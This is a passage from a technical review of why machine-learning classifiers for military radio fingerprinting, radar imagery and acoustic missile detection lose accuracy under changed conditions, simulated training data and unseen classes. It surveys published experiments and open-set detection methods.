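| DARPA Wi-Fi, not equalised | 44.1 | 1.3 | 1 and 2 |

The paper's abstract reports a fall from 85 to 9 per cent, which corresponds most closely to the shared antenna.

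When the radios had separate antennas, a network could identify each one from its position on the ceiling. Al-Shawabka and colleagues recorded on ten days, trained a network on each day's data and tested it on all ten. Accuracy averaged 14.5 per cent over the hundred combinations, which is the average that perfect scores on the ten same-day tests and random guessing on the other ninety would give. They conclude that the networks told the radios apart by their channels alone.

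When the signals travelled by cable, the network's accuracy on another day was 29.7 per cent, six times the guessing rate, so the network had learned something lasting about the transmitters. Al-Shawabka and colleagues argue that it could do so because the channel was the same for every radio and no longer helped to distinguish them. But the classifier still lost two-thirds of its same-day accuracy, and changing echoes cannot explain that loss because the signals never travelled through the air.

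The team also put ten of the radios in an anechoic (echo-absorbing) chamber, 12 feet from the receiver. They describe the results as similar to those over the cable. That claim is hard to assess because they state that they recorded in the chamber on only one day, but also report a test there on a different day from training.

DARPA's collection is larger and more varied, with about 5,000 Wi-Fi devices that do not share identical chips. The reported fall in accuracy from 30 to 17 per cent is for a 50-layer network on equalised signals. The same-day test had 100 devices and the other-day test had 50, so random guessing would score 1 per cent and 2 per cent respectively. Fewer devices should make a task easier, which suggests that the fall would have been larger with equal numbers. The size of the effect in these data also depends heavily on the network, since a shallower one scored 21.0 per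 cent on the same day and 23.2 per cent on another.

Equalisation lowered the 50-layer network's same-day accuracy from 44.1 to 30.8 per cent and raised its other-day accuracy from 1.3 to 17.5 per cent. This would be expected if the network had been using the channel to recognise devices, because equalisation removes the channel's effects, which help only on the day of training.

A test on mixed days can hide all of this. Al-Shawabka and colleagues trained the 50-layer network on equalised signals from a mixture of days and tested it on a mixture, again with 100 devices, and it reached 75.1 per cent. A developer who pooled several days of recordings and split them at random would see a similar score, and could easily mistake it for performance on a new day.

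Noise alone can have a similar effect. DARPA's data also include ADS-B signals, the broadcasts in which aircraft report their position. The team sorted the transmissions of 100 aircraft transponders by signal-to-noise ratio and combined the slices of each transmission into one decision. A network trained on the strongest signals identified 53 per cent of transmissions of medium strength and 16 per cent of weak ones. A network trained on the weak signals identified 93 per cent of the medium ones and 89 per cent of the strong ones. A classifier trained only on clean recordings may fail at long range, where the signal is weaker, even if the transmitter and surroundings stay the same.

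A classifier trained on a transmitter's signals at only one frequency may fail at others. *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?* (Han, 2026) cites work by Gutierrez del Arroyo and colleagues in which a model was trained on one frequency channel and its accuracy fell to near the guessing rate on a distant channel. Accuracy recovered only when the training data spanned several channels.

### Switching the radios off and on

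Experimenters may also switch the radios off between days of recording. AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023) investigated this as a further cause of failure in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*. They connected six transmitters of the same model, one at a time, to a single receiver by cable. They recorded each for five minutes and restarted both transmitter and receiver after every recording. After completing 13 rounds over three days, they trained a 50-layer network on some of the rounds and tested it on another. Its average accuracy was between 30 and 60 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Adding rounds to the training set did not help, even though with 12 rounds in training, some always came from the same day as the test round.

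For comparison, the team recorded each transmitter for three days without a break and cut every recording into ten pieces. When the training and test pieces came from the same recordings, the network's error rate was only about 1 per cent. The pieces could be days apart, so the passage of time had done little harm.

Over a cable, there is hardly any channel to correct, so something in the transmitter or the receiver must have changed between recordings, or in the connection between them, since the team also swapped transmitters each time. Estimating the channel better or training on more varied surroundings would therefore not be enough to fix the problem. AlHazbi and colleagues calibrated the radios before every measurement to rule out oscillator drift. They suspect that restarting the software alters internal settings in the radio's digital circuits or its converters. If they are right,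 Fᵢ and Gⱼ in the formula are not constants, and the classifier has to recognise a device whose distortion differs from one session to the next.

The near-perfect score calls for more caution than the low one. Each transmitter had only one unbroken recording, during which neither it nor the receiver restarted. Any signal property set when either radio started up would therefore identify the recording, and with it the label, as reliably as the transmitter's manufacturing flaws. The experiment shows that a session stays recognisable for three days, but not that the network recognised the transmitter. AlHazbi and colleagues raise the possibility that the receiver may add random artefacts each time it restarts, and leave restarting only one of the two radios to future work.

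In *Shifting Signatures*, a later study from the same group, Irfan, Oligeri and Sciancalepore (2025) found that fingerprints also change when an operator reloads the transmitter's firmware. In *Beyond Static Signatures*, Oligeri and Sciancalepore (2026) analyse what happens when the configuration of the radio's programmable chip is reloaded, with software-defined radios at both ends of the link. The transmitter therefore seems to account for at least part of the change in fingerprints.

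The 2023 result may explain some of the fall in accuracy that Al-Shawabka and colleagues measured over a cable in 2020, but the two experiments can't be compared directly. AlHazbi and colleagues call their own low scores consistent with that fall, but point out that Al-Shawabka and colleagues did not report whether they switched their radios off between days. The 2020 experiment also used 20 radios sending Wi-Fi frames at 2.4 GHz, while the 2023 experiment used six sending a simpler modulation at 900 MHz. An accuracy of 30 per cent is six times the guessing rate with 20 radios but less than twice the guessing rate with six. Accuracy fell sharply over a cable in both experiments, but how much of the 2020 loss came from restarts, temperature or reattached plugs is unknown.

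AlHazbi and colleagues also tested over the air, where these causes combine. They placed a transmitter and a receiver 10 metres apart in different rooms of a house, with two people walking about, and restarted the radios between recordings over four days. Average accuracy with raw I/Q samples was again around 50 per cent. Individual trials varied so much that some exceeded 80 per cent, and the team warns that a single lucky run could support an exceptional claim.

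Device and session also overlap in a public collection of 122 Wi-Fi radios, all of the same model. Han measured how much information a recording from this collection gives about which radio sent it. Identifying one radio among 122 takes log₂ 122 = 6.93 bits, and Han estimated that a recording supplies at least 3.34 bits, roughly enough to narrow the field to 12 radios. But the collection contains only one session for each radio, so Han concludes that nobody can separate the identity of the device from the effects of the session. The figure is somewhat provisional, because Han chose this version of the estimate after an uncalibrated version had changed sign.

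All the radios in the restart experiments were software-defined, and AlHazbi and colleagues tested only one model of radio. A radar with dedicated hardware may start up more consistently, but its crew still switches off the transmitter to move it, and an aircraft's warning receiver restarts between flights. A fingerprint that lasts only until the next restart would let an operator follow a radar during an engagement, but not recognise it a week later.

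### Errors that repeat

A classifier that has learned the wrong part of the signal can make systematic mistakes. In July 2025, the *Adversarial-Driven* study, whose signal model appears above, reported a laboratory experiment with four transmitters and a receiver, with no direct line of sight between them. The network reached 99.95 per cent accuracy in training. When tested on signals recorded two hours later on the same day, with the transmitters in another location, it labelled transmitter 4 as transmitter 3 in 98.7 per cent of cases.

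Earlier work attributed such swaps to similar channels. The researchers found correlations well below 0.5 between the channels in the training and test recordings, so they rejected that explanation and blamed the network's failure to generalise. A shift in relative oscillator frequency, as in the example of radios 7 and 9, could produce the same swap, but they did not test for it.

In a second experiment, the transmitters sent an identical frame every time instead of random data, and accuracy now stayed high on later recordings. To check whether the network had learned the hardware, the researchers tested it on another radio that was absent from the training data. When this radio sent the same frame, the network labelled it radio 4 in 98.1 per cent of cases. When it sent random data, the most common label was radio 3, at 48.0 per cent. The network had only four labels to choose from, so some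 error was expected, but it is surprising that almost all the identical frames received the same label, because the new radio's hardware differed from radio 4's.

The study concludes that the network had stored features of the location, the receiver's surroundings and the frame, mixed with those of the hardware. Signals that reach a fixed receiver in one room tend to arrive by the same few dominant paths, so a signal from an unfamiliar radio resembles the training data in that respect. The evidence that the network stored features of the frame is direct, because changing the frame changed the result. The evidence for location and surroundings is weaker, because the receiver never moved and the paper's list of recordings gives the same location for training and test in the second experiment, although its discussion says that they differed. To separate these influences, the researchers would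 have had to move the receiver while keeping the radios and the frame unchanged.

Requiring a high softmax score did little to keep out the unknown transmitter. When the researchers rejected every answer with a probability below 0.95, the network still accepted at least 79 per cent of that transmitter's signals.

When the classifier gives a radar the same wrong name 98 times in 100, further observations only make the wrong answer look better supported. Random errors would produce conflicting labels for the same radar, which a military analyst might notice.

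### Coarser labels and other data sets

Many military tasks do not require identifying an individual device. Classifying the hardware model or the modulation should be more robust, because the features that define these classes are larger or recur across many devices.

Han's study offers some support for this at the level of the hardware family. It used 134 Wi-Fi devices from four generations of chips and tested whether a model could identify the generation of a device that was absent from its training data, so recognising the individual device could not help. Han then repeated the test 999 times with the devices sorted at random into groups of the same sizes. The real generations scored higher than every random grouping, and the same happened with 15 devices of three models that use LoRa, a long-range radio protocol. But on the Wi-Fi data, even the real grouping scored slightly below zero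 bits, so the test did not establish that the model could extract any usable information about the generation. The generations were also in different places in the testbed, which may account for part of their advantage over the random groupings.

Modulation recognition relies on a pattern that the transmitter's designer intended, but it is also sensitive to conditions. A frequency offset of one-thousandth of the sampling rate rotates the signal's phase by 46 degrees over a recording of 128 samples. That is more than the 45 degrees between neighboring phases in 8-PSK, a modulation that encodes data in eight phases. The sampling rate also matters, because a filter seven samples long covers almost two symbols at four samples per symbol but less than one at eight. A pattern that the filter learned at one rate will therefore not match at the other.

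Henneke and Kurth summarise earlier work showing that modulation classifiers trained on one data set typically do not generalise well to data collected under different conditions. Their own experiment tested a related task, recognising communication protocols. They invented 1,000 protocols with random modulations and frame structures, simulated signals for each, and added noise, frequency offsets and echoes. They trained a network on these signals to convert each burst into 128 numbers, then applied it to 880 bursts from real recordings that were not used in training. They counted two bursts as the same type if their sets of numbers were close enough.

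They set the threshold so that only one in 10,000 pairs of different types passed as a match. At that setting, one of the best versions of the network matched 58 per cent of the pairs of the same type, on average over ten training runs. Another version, trained with the same loss function but on rows of I/Q samples instead of a time-frequency picture, matched 30 per cent. With 26 statistics that engineers had designed for modulation recognition, the figure was 12 per cent. What a network learns from one source of data can therefore carry over to another, but how well depends strongly on the form of the input.

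These percentages are not classification accuracies, and the conditions were favourable. Henneke and Kurth kept only bursts at least 200 times as powerful as the noise (23 decibels), and all recorded signals of a given type had the same sampling rate. The real bursts came from three public collections, and 11 of the 18 signal types appear in only one of them. For those types, matching bursts always come from the same collection, so the score may reflect similar recording conditions as well as a shared protocol.

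## Changes in viewing conditions, and training on simulated data

Armed forces can seldom obtain an adversary's equipment, such as a missile launcher, so they train classifiers on whatever their sensors happened to collect or on simulated recordings. Both kinds of training data differ from what the sensor receives in the field. Researchers have measured the resulting drop in performance mostly in radar images of vehicles, and there is much less evidence for radar waveforms and sound.

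### Why military data are scarce and one-sided

The military news site Defense One contrasts armed forces with makers of driverless cars in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Carmakers can photograph more pedestrians and streetlights whenever they need to. A military may have plenty of overhead images from satellites and drones but very few from other viewpoints, because it had no use for them on the battlefield.

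Even with full access to the vehicles, the number of recordings needed grows quickly. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) simulated ten vehicles at every half-degree of heading and three heights of view, which produced 21,600 images. Thirty variants of the ground beneath the vehicles raised the total to 648,000. Turrets that turn, doors that open, removable fuel tanks and different radars would multiply it again. Camus and colleagues conclude that measuring all these combinations is infeasible. They work for a French simulation company and the French defence ministry, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it.

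Collecting real measurements takes a lot of work. In a recent Chinese project, eight people spent six months recording 40 types of civilian vehicle with a radar on a drone, and 16 more spent about four months labelling and checking the images (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *ATRNet-STAR*). The team could hire these vehicles and park them where it wanted. Liu and colleagues estimate that more than half of all studies in the field still rely on MSTAR, for which US defence agencies recorded images of ten military vehicles in the 1990s.

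### How the view changes a radar image

The depression angle is the angle below the horizontal at which the radar looks down at its target. An imaging radar places each echo according to its distance, so a vehicle's height affects the picture in two ways. The vehicle blocks the beam and leaves a shadow on the ground behind it. Its top is also closer to the radar than its base, so the top appears shifted towards the radar, an effect called layover. For height h and depression angle θ,

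shadow length = h / tan θ and shift of the top = h · tan θ

A vehicle 2.5 metres high viewed at 15° casts a shadow 9.3 metres long, and its top shifts by 0.7 metres. At 60°, the shadow is 1.4 metres long and the shift is 4.3 metres.

The vehicle's heading also matters, because a flat plate sends a strong echo back only when it faces the radar. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* that the gun barrel of a T-72 tank shows up best when the radar views it from the side. They also show that the strength of the clutter (echoes from soil and vegetation) changes how adjacent parts of the vehicle look. Some of the radar's energy bounces between the vehicle and the ground before it returns, so the same tank looks different on tarmac and on rough soil. Two tanks of the same type may also carry different equipment,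 such as side skirts, and researchers call these differences variants or configurations.

### What MSTAR scores measure

In MSTAR's standard test, developers train a network on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on 3,203 images taken at 15°. Networks now score about 99 per cent, but the test is not much harder than a random split. The two-degree change lengthens the shadow of a 2.5-metre vehicle by only about a metre, and *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that the two sets have almost identical headings and the same background.

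Researchers call MSTAR tests with a larger change between training and test images "extended operating conditions". The most common one uses training images taken at 17° and test images taken at steeper angles. According to the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), methods averaged 98.15 per cent accuracy at 30° but 76.32 per cent at 45°, where the best method reached 91.72 per cent. These tests had only three vehicle types, so guessing would score 33 per cent. MSTAR can't support a much harder version because only four of its ten classes have images at 30°, as *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) points out.

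Tests on variants keep the viewing angle almost constant. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) used two configurations of the BMP-2 infantry vehicle and five of the T-72, all at 15° or 17°, and describes its network as resilient to differences in configuration. The same network scored above 94 per cent on four classes at 30°. Neither result shows how the network would perform if the configuration and the angle changed together.

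A larger problem is that a network can score well on MSTAR even when the vehicle is removed from the images. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, set the central 96 by 96 pixels of every 128 by 128 image to zero in both training and testing. This left only a border of ground 16 pixels wide, yet the network identified the vehicle correctly in 73.3 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With a 64 by 64 square removed instead, accuracy was 74.9 per cent. The smaller square may have left part of the vehicle's shadow visible, and Shaya cites an earlier experiment in which a network scored 77.0 per cent on shadows alone. But the larger square would have removed much more of any shadow, and accuracy barely changed, so most of the information probably came from the ground.

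The likely reason is how the agencies collected the images. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) explains that all the images of one vehicle type often share a single background. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) adds that networks can recognise the clutter's texture, and that relying on it barely lowers their scores on the standard test because the training and test backgrounds are correlated. This is the kind of shortcut that Geirhos and colleagues described, and Shaya traces the first warnings about it to 2004 and 2005.

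The vehicle alone is enough to classify the images, since a network that Shaya showed only the central 64-pixel square scored 98.5 per cent. But a network trained on whole images does not have to rely on the vehicle. In an experiment by Belloni and colleagues that Shaya cites, removing the clutter cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98 to 33 per cent, and masking the target cut it to 27 per cent. Part of the drop from removing the clutter may come from the editing itself, because blank areas are unfamiliar to a network trained on complete images.

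### What larger collections reveal

ATRNet-STAR varies the conditions far more than MSTAR does, with five scenes, four depression angles, two frequency bands and four polarisations (combinations of the wave's orientation on transmission and reception). Shaya notes that the advertised total of 194,324 images includes each one twice, in two coordinate systems. Liu and colleagues tested ten networks on it. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ConvNeXt (first trained on photographs), SARATR-X (first trained on about 180,000 radar images) and the best of the ten. Random guessing would score 2.5 per cent.

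| Training data | Test data | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 70% of images | Remaining 30% | 96.0 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| X band | Ku band | 88.4 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| One polarisation | Other three | 83.1 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Depression 15° | Depression 30° | 63.2 | 58.1 | 63.2 |
| Depression 15° | Depression 45° | 45.1 | 41.2 | 45.1 |
| Depression 15° | Depression 60° | 21.3 | 20.5 | 21.3 |
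| Headings 0–60° | Headings 60–360° | 21.1 | 26.4 | 29.0 |
| Two open scenes | Three cluttered scenes | 16.5 | 19.5 | 33.6 |

Changes of frequency band and polarisation lowered scores modestly, while changes of angle or scene lowered every network's score drastically. The random split had about three times as many training images as the other tests, which accounts for some of the difference. It can't account for most of it, because ConvNeXt scored 88 per cent on the band test, which had 27,711 training images, and 21 per cent on the heading test, which had 18,636.

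In the heading test, ConvNeXt scored 36.6 per cent at 300–360° but 13.5 per cent at 120–180°. A vehicle's left and right sides are nearly mirror images, so views at 300–360° probably resemble mirrored views from the training headings of 0–60°.

Shaya repeated the change-of-scene test with parts of each image blanked out. On whole images, accuracy was 96.8 per cent for held-back images from the training scenes and 22.8 per cent for images from new scenes. With only the background visible, accuracy fell from 75.6 to 6.9 per cent, and with only an 80-pixel square around the vehicle visible, it fell from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent. Hiding the background therefore raised accuracy in the new scenes by eight percentage points, which is direct evidence that the background had been causing errors there.

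However, about 64 points of the loss remained after most of the background was removed. One reason may be that buildings and trees in the cluttered scenes hide parts of the vehicles or add their own echoes on top, as Liu and colleagues observe. Another may be that the experiment did not fully isolate the vehicle. The median vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45 pixels, so about two-thirds of the 80-pixel square was still background.

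Prior training on radar images did not remove the shortcut. When the vehicle was hidden, SARATR-X was 4 to 6 points more accurate than ConvNeXt on the standard tests of both collections, so it had learned more from the background. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X's first training task, filling in masked parts of radar images, taught it the texture of terrain, but did not test this. It is unclear which network copes better with a new scene, because ConvNeXt was 6 points more accurate than SARATR-X in Shaya's experiment but 3 points less accurate in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

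Shaya also varied the depression angle while keeping the training set at 230 images per vehicle type. Mean accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39 per cent at 30° and 26 per cent at 45°. Results varied widely, ranging from 36.7 to 72.5 per cent at a 15° gap. Images taken at 60° were the hardest to classify. Shaya tentatively attributes this to shadows, layover and the main reflecting parts changing fastest at steep angles. Geometrically, this is true of layover, but shadow length changes most at shallow angles.

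Adding training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed fixed. At 45°, a network trained at 30° scored 71.0 per cent, one trained at 30° and 60° scored 71.3, and one trained at 15° and 30° scored 63.9. Shaya did not test whether extra angles would help if they came with extra images.

Military collections usually have many views of some vehicles and few of others, which lowers accuracy further. Shaya trained networks on images at 15° and tested them at 60°. Accuracy was 22.4 per cent when no vehicle type had training images at 60°. When 30 of the 40 types had some training images at 60°, accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0 per cent. The network assigned 89.5 per cent of the images of those ten to one of the 30 types, apparently because it had learned to associate steep views with those types. It identified the 30 types correctly in 68.6 per cent of cases, so a user who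 checked only those would not have noticed the problem.

### Training on simulated radar images

A simulator can produce the missing views. Camus and colleagues start from a three-dimensional model of a vehicle on a patch of ground. Their program, Salsa, traces rays as they bounce off the scene and calculates the field reflected to the radar from the last surface each ray hits. A single graphics card produced 21,600 training images in about seven minutes. The team used vehicle models from the internet without adjusting them to match MSTAR. Networks trained on these images alone classified up to 86 per cent of measured MSTAR images correctly, compared with about 99 per cent for networks trained on measured images.

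Part of the remaining gap depends on how the simulator treats the ground. The team trained networks on several versions of the images, identical except for the ground, and tested them all on MSTAR:

| Simulated ground | Accuracy on measured images (%) |
|---|---|
| No bounces between vehicle and ground | 77.9 |
| Flat ground | 79.4 |
| Nine rough surfaces | 82.3 to 86.4 |
| All nine mixed | 86.5 |

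A developer can't pick the best rough surface without measured images to test on, so the result for the mixture is more relevant to an unfamiliar battlefield. Averaging five networks trained on the mixture raised that result to 87 per cent.

The comparison with 99 per cent is not quite fair, because a network trained on simulated images cannot learn MSTAR's backgrounds. But Shaya's network scored 98.5 per cent on the central square alone, which suggests that most of the 12-point gap comes from differences between the simulated and measured vehicles. Camus and colleagues were also testing their own simulator, on vehicles that they believe stood in a single field, so accuracy could be lower on more varied ground.

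The public SAMPLE data set, designed for studying this gap, pairs about 1,300 measured images of ten vehicle types with simulated images made for the same angles. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) explains that the simulated ground is a uniform random surface, so its brightness and grain differ visibly from those of the measured images. In other respects SAMPLE makes the task easier. Its creators used detailed records to match the models to the real vehicles, and included only headings between 10° and 80°. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* points out that the creators also shifted the measured images so that each vehicle sits exactly where it does in the simulated one.

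Camus and colleagues report that Inkawhich and colleagues reached almost 95 per cent on SAMPLE's measured images after training only on simulated ones. In their own earlier study, Camus and colleagues found that the result dropped to 66 per cent when the set-up was slightly less favourable. They were promoting a rival method, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, a drop is plausible, because intelligence analysts who have only photographs of a foreign launcher cannot match a model to it as closely as SAMPLE's creators did.

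### Simulated radar pulses

Radar pulses should be easier to simulate than vehicles, because a formula defines each one. Yet Itkin and Levanon, in *Ambiguity Function Based Radar Waveform Classification and Unsupervised Adaptation*, state that a classifier trained on simulated pulses will fail on recordings of real, uncooperative radars. They did not test this, because all their signals were simulated, but they did measure the effect of more noise. On nine kinds of pulse, their network scored 98.9 per cent when noise was ten times as strong as the signal. Without adaptation, it scored only 49.8 per cent when noise was 25 times as strong. This drop shows that the classifier was sensitive to a change in noise level, but it does not measure the gap between simulated and real signals.

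Few studies could have measured that gap, because very few papers on classifying radar pulses use experimental data, as White, Hosford and Ritchie (2026) observe in *RadarML*. Their paper introduces a public collection of about two million pulses of twelve kinds, transmitted and received in an echo-absorbing chamber. Developers could use it to test classifiers trained on simulated pulses, but the paper does not report such a test. The recordings are also cleaner than real interceptions. They contain no echoes from hills or buildings, and because one device both sent and received the pulses, they probably contain little of the frequency offset between separate oscillators that misled the fingerprint classifiers.

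Other public data are less useful. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos, 2026) combined four public sets covering 54 radar waveforms. All four contain artificially generated signals, and only RadarML's were transmitted over the air. The nearest measured result is Henneke and Kurth's test on communication signals. It is weak evidence about radar, because radar pulses have a different structure and radar operators may be trying to avoid recognition.

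### Distant missiles in Ukraine

Zvook is a Ukrainian network of listening stations that detects missiles, drones and aircraft by sound. Each station has a mirror that focuses sound on a microphone, and a neural network searches the audio for engine noise. Its makers described its development in *Hear and destroy*, an Ekonomichna Pravda interview given when about 40 stations were running.

The developers first trained the network on recordings from the internet, including phone videos of missiles passing close overhead. The stations had to detect distant missiles, which sound different. Air absorbs high frequencies more than low ones, so an engine sounds duller from farther away. A missile's pitch also drops abruptly as it passes overhead but changes slowly when it is distant. The phones' poor microphones added to the mismatch, which the developers called a domain shift.

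Early on, the probability of accurate detection was only about 50 per cent. It is unclear from the interview whether this was the share of missiles detected or the share of alarms that were real. Versions that had worked in the laboratory sometimes failed once installed, and the team drove 300 kilometres there and back to repair them. For a time the network also misclassified mooing cows as missiles, which took a month to correct because the developers could find few recordings of cows. As in the earlier example of a patrol, targets made up only about 0.1 per cent of the sounds, so even rare mistakes of this kind could have produced most of the alarms.

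The developers needed recordings of distant missiles to train the network, but the stations could not save such recordings automatically until the network could recognise the missiles. People had to find examples by listening, and it took four months to collect enough. Zvook could get enough recordings only because Russia kept firing missiles over the stations, and a military preparing for a war that has not begun has no such source of data.

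Zvook's makers claimed that the probability of error was "heading towards zero" and that false alarms no longer occurred. AlgorithmWatch's *From cloning actors' voices to detecting missiles* (2022) made the first claim stronger, reporting that missed detections had reached zero. Neither article gives test data or an independent check. The interview is good evidence that the early recordings were unsuitable, but weak evidence of how well the later system worked.

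### The US Air Force test of 2021

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile, which its sensor viewed at an angle. It then had to find several, which a different sensor viewed from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its own accuracy at 90 per cent.

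The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The Air Force has not published the test's design, and Simpson's account omits the kind of sensor, the number of images, the possible labels and the score that guessing would have achieved. It is unclear whether the 25 per cent reflects missed missiles, false detections or both, and how the program expressed its confidence. The two figures come from a general's spoken summary, and without these details they can't be compared directly with the benchmark results.

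Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, saying "It's because we fed it the wrong training data." This is a plausible explanation of the low accuracy. Data from one oblique view contain no examples of a missile seen from above, and on ATRNet-STAR none of the ten networks scored above 21.3 per cent when the depression angle went from 15° to 60°. The choice of algorithm still made some difference on ATRNet-STAR, where the ten networks scored between 12.9 and 33.6 per cent on the cluttered scenes after training on the same images.

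His explanation is less convincing for the 90 per cent confidence. Hein and colleagues showed with their training penalty that developers have some control, though limited, over how confident a program is on unfamiliar input, even if their data cover only one view. The Air Force's data were not wrong in themselves, since they may have suited the first sensor well. Adding images from above would probably have raised the program's accuracy above 25 per cent, but it might have been just as confident and just as wrong with a third sensor.

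## Signals from classes absent in training

The Air Force's program failed on a familiar kind of object seen from a new angle. A radar that enters service after developers have collected their training data is a harder case, because none of the classifier's labels is correct for it. Militaries also deliberately hold some signals back. *Contrasting Time-Frequency Representations for Unknown Waveform Detection* (Wei, Saha and colleagues, 2025) singles out these "war-reserve" waveforms as a reason to build classifiers that can flag a signal as new.

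Open-set recognition is the task of labelling known classes correctly while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the broader task of flagging inputs from a different distribution than the training data. The two fields share most of their methods.

### Why a fixed list guarantees an error

A classifier with K labels and no output for "none of these" mislabels every signal from an unseen class. If a share π of field signals comes from unseen classes, and the classifier errs on a share ε of the known ones, then

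total error = (1 − π)ε + π

If the error rate on known classes (ε) is 1 per cent and 5 per cent of signals come from classes absent in training (π), the total error rate is 5.95 per cent. Better training on the known classes cannot bring it below 5 per cent. An ordinary test set has no signals from absent classes (π = 0), so its score does not include the errors they cause.

Most methods for detecting unseen classes compute a score S(x) that should be high for familiar recordings and low for unfamiliar ones. The system reports its usual label if S(x) is at least a threshold τ, and "unknown" otherwise. Raising τ catches more unseen classes but also rejects more known signals. An alternative is to add an "other" label and train it on assorted signals, but the network then learns to recognise those particular signals, and a new radar may resemble a known radar more than it resembles any of them.

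### Scores from the network's outputs

The usual baseline for S(x) is the largest softmax probability, max pₖ. Softmax discards the overall level of the label scores zₖ, which researchers call logits. Two alternatives keep it. The maximum logit score is simply max zₖ, and the energy score combines all the logits:

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

A low energy is meant to indicate a familiar input, so a system would use −E(x) as its S(x). Suppose one recording produces logits of 6, 1 and 0, and another produces 10, 5 and 4. Softmax gives the top label 99.1 per cent in both cases because the differences between the logits are the same, but the energies are about −6.0 and −10.0.

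This difference helps if known signals usually have energies near −10 and unfamiliar ones match the network's filters less well. An energy threshold of −8 would then reject the first recording, whereas a softmax threshold would treat both recordings the same. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker activations in a network's later layers, which suggests that the energy difference will often help.

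But the training loss, −ln p, does not control the energy. Adding any amount c(x) to all the logits for a recording leaves the loss unchanged and lowers the energy by c(x). Training therefore does not ensure that familiar signals have higher logits. A faint recording of a known radar may also match the filters weakly, have an energy of −6 and be rejected. The opposite error can occur when an unfamiliar recording has a large amplitude. Under the theorem of Hein and colleagues, the gaps between a ReLU network's logits keep growing as the input grows. If the largest logit grows too, the energy falls without limit, and the unfamiliar signal can be scored as more familiar than any training example.

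### Distance, reconstruction error and OpenMax

Other methods compare the recording with the training data more directly. Let φ(x) be the list of features that a late layer of the network computes, scaled to length 1. Averaging φ over the training recordings of class k, and scaling the result to length 1, gives a prototype μₖ. If the classifier's answer is k, the distance

d(x) = ‖φ(x) − μₖ‖

measures how typical the recording is of that class. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustAgent-RFF*, turn this distance into a score by calculating what share of the class's training recordings lie farther from the prototype. (They are not the group that built ATRNet-STAR.) A recording farther out than 97 per cent of the training examples scores 0.03.

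This method is weak because the network learned its features to separate the known classes from one another. A property that distinguishes a new radar from all of them may not have helped with that task, so φ may not include it. Wei and colleagues similarly criticize methods that only add a threshold to a trained classifier.

Reconstruction methods use a second network, an encoder–decoder, which compresses a recording into a few numbers and then tries to restore it. Its error is

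r(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where x̂ is the restored version and n is the number of values in the recording. If developers train the encoder–decoder on one class only, it should restore that class well and others badly, so a large r(x) suggests an unknown signal.

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016, gives the classifier an extra output for "unknown". Developers first average the logits of correctly classified training examples of each class. They then fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances from that average. For a new recording at distance dₖ from class k's average, the fitted curve gives

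wₖ = 1 − exp(−(dₖ/λₖ)^κₖ)

where λₖ and κₖ are the fitted scale and shape. The value wₖ is near 0 for a typical distance and near 1 for an extreme one. OpenMax moves a share wₖ of the class's logit to the "unknown" output, with smaller adjustments for lower-ranked labels, and then applies softmax to all K + 1 values.

The logits 6, 1 and 0 again serve as an example, with only the top one adjusted. If w is 0.9, OpenMax moves 5.4 to "unknown" and leaves 0.6, which gives "unknown" a probability of 97.6 per cent. If w is 0.1, the two values swap and the original label gets 97.6 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the Weibull curve fits the few most distant training examples.

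### A comparison on radar pulses

*Radar Emitter Signal Intra-Pulse Modulation Open Set Recognition* (2023), from Xidian University in China, compares three of these methods on simulated radar pulses. The researchers generated eleven kinds of modulation at signal-to-noise ratios from about −10 to 10 decibels. They withheld some kinds from training and repeated the experiment for every possible choice of withheld kinds. When they trained on ten kinds, the ordinary classifier correctly labelled 98.9 per cent of test pulses of those kinds.

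They set every threshold using only known pulses, to keep accuracy on known classes near a chosen level. The table gives the percentage of unknown pulses each method rejected.

| Method | 10 known kinds, 95% accuracy | 10 known kinds, 80% accuracy | 6 known kinds, 95% accuracy | 6 known kinds, 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 57.5 | 71.8 | 50.9 | 66.8 |
| Reconstruction error | 52.5 | 67.6 | 57.7 | 69.8 |
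| OpenMax | 16.7 | 62.1 | 27.9 | 58.1 |

Even the best method accepted more than 40 per cent of unknown pulses as known at the stricter setting. With ten known kinds, lowering the accuracy on known pulses from 95 to 80 per cent raised the maximum logit's detection rate for unknown pulses by 14 points, or about one point for each point of accuracy lost. That is a poor trade where unknown signals are rare, because most reports of "unknown" would be false, as with the threat alarms on the earlier patrol.

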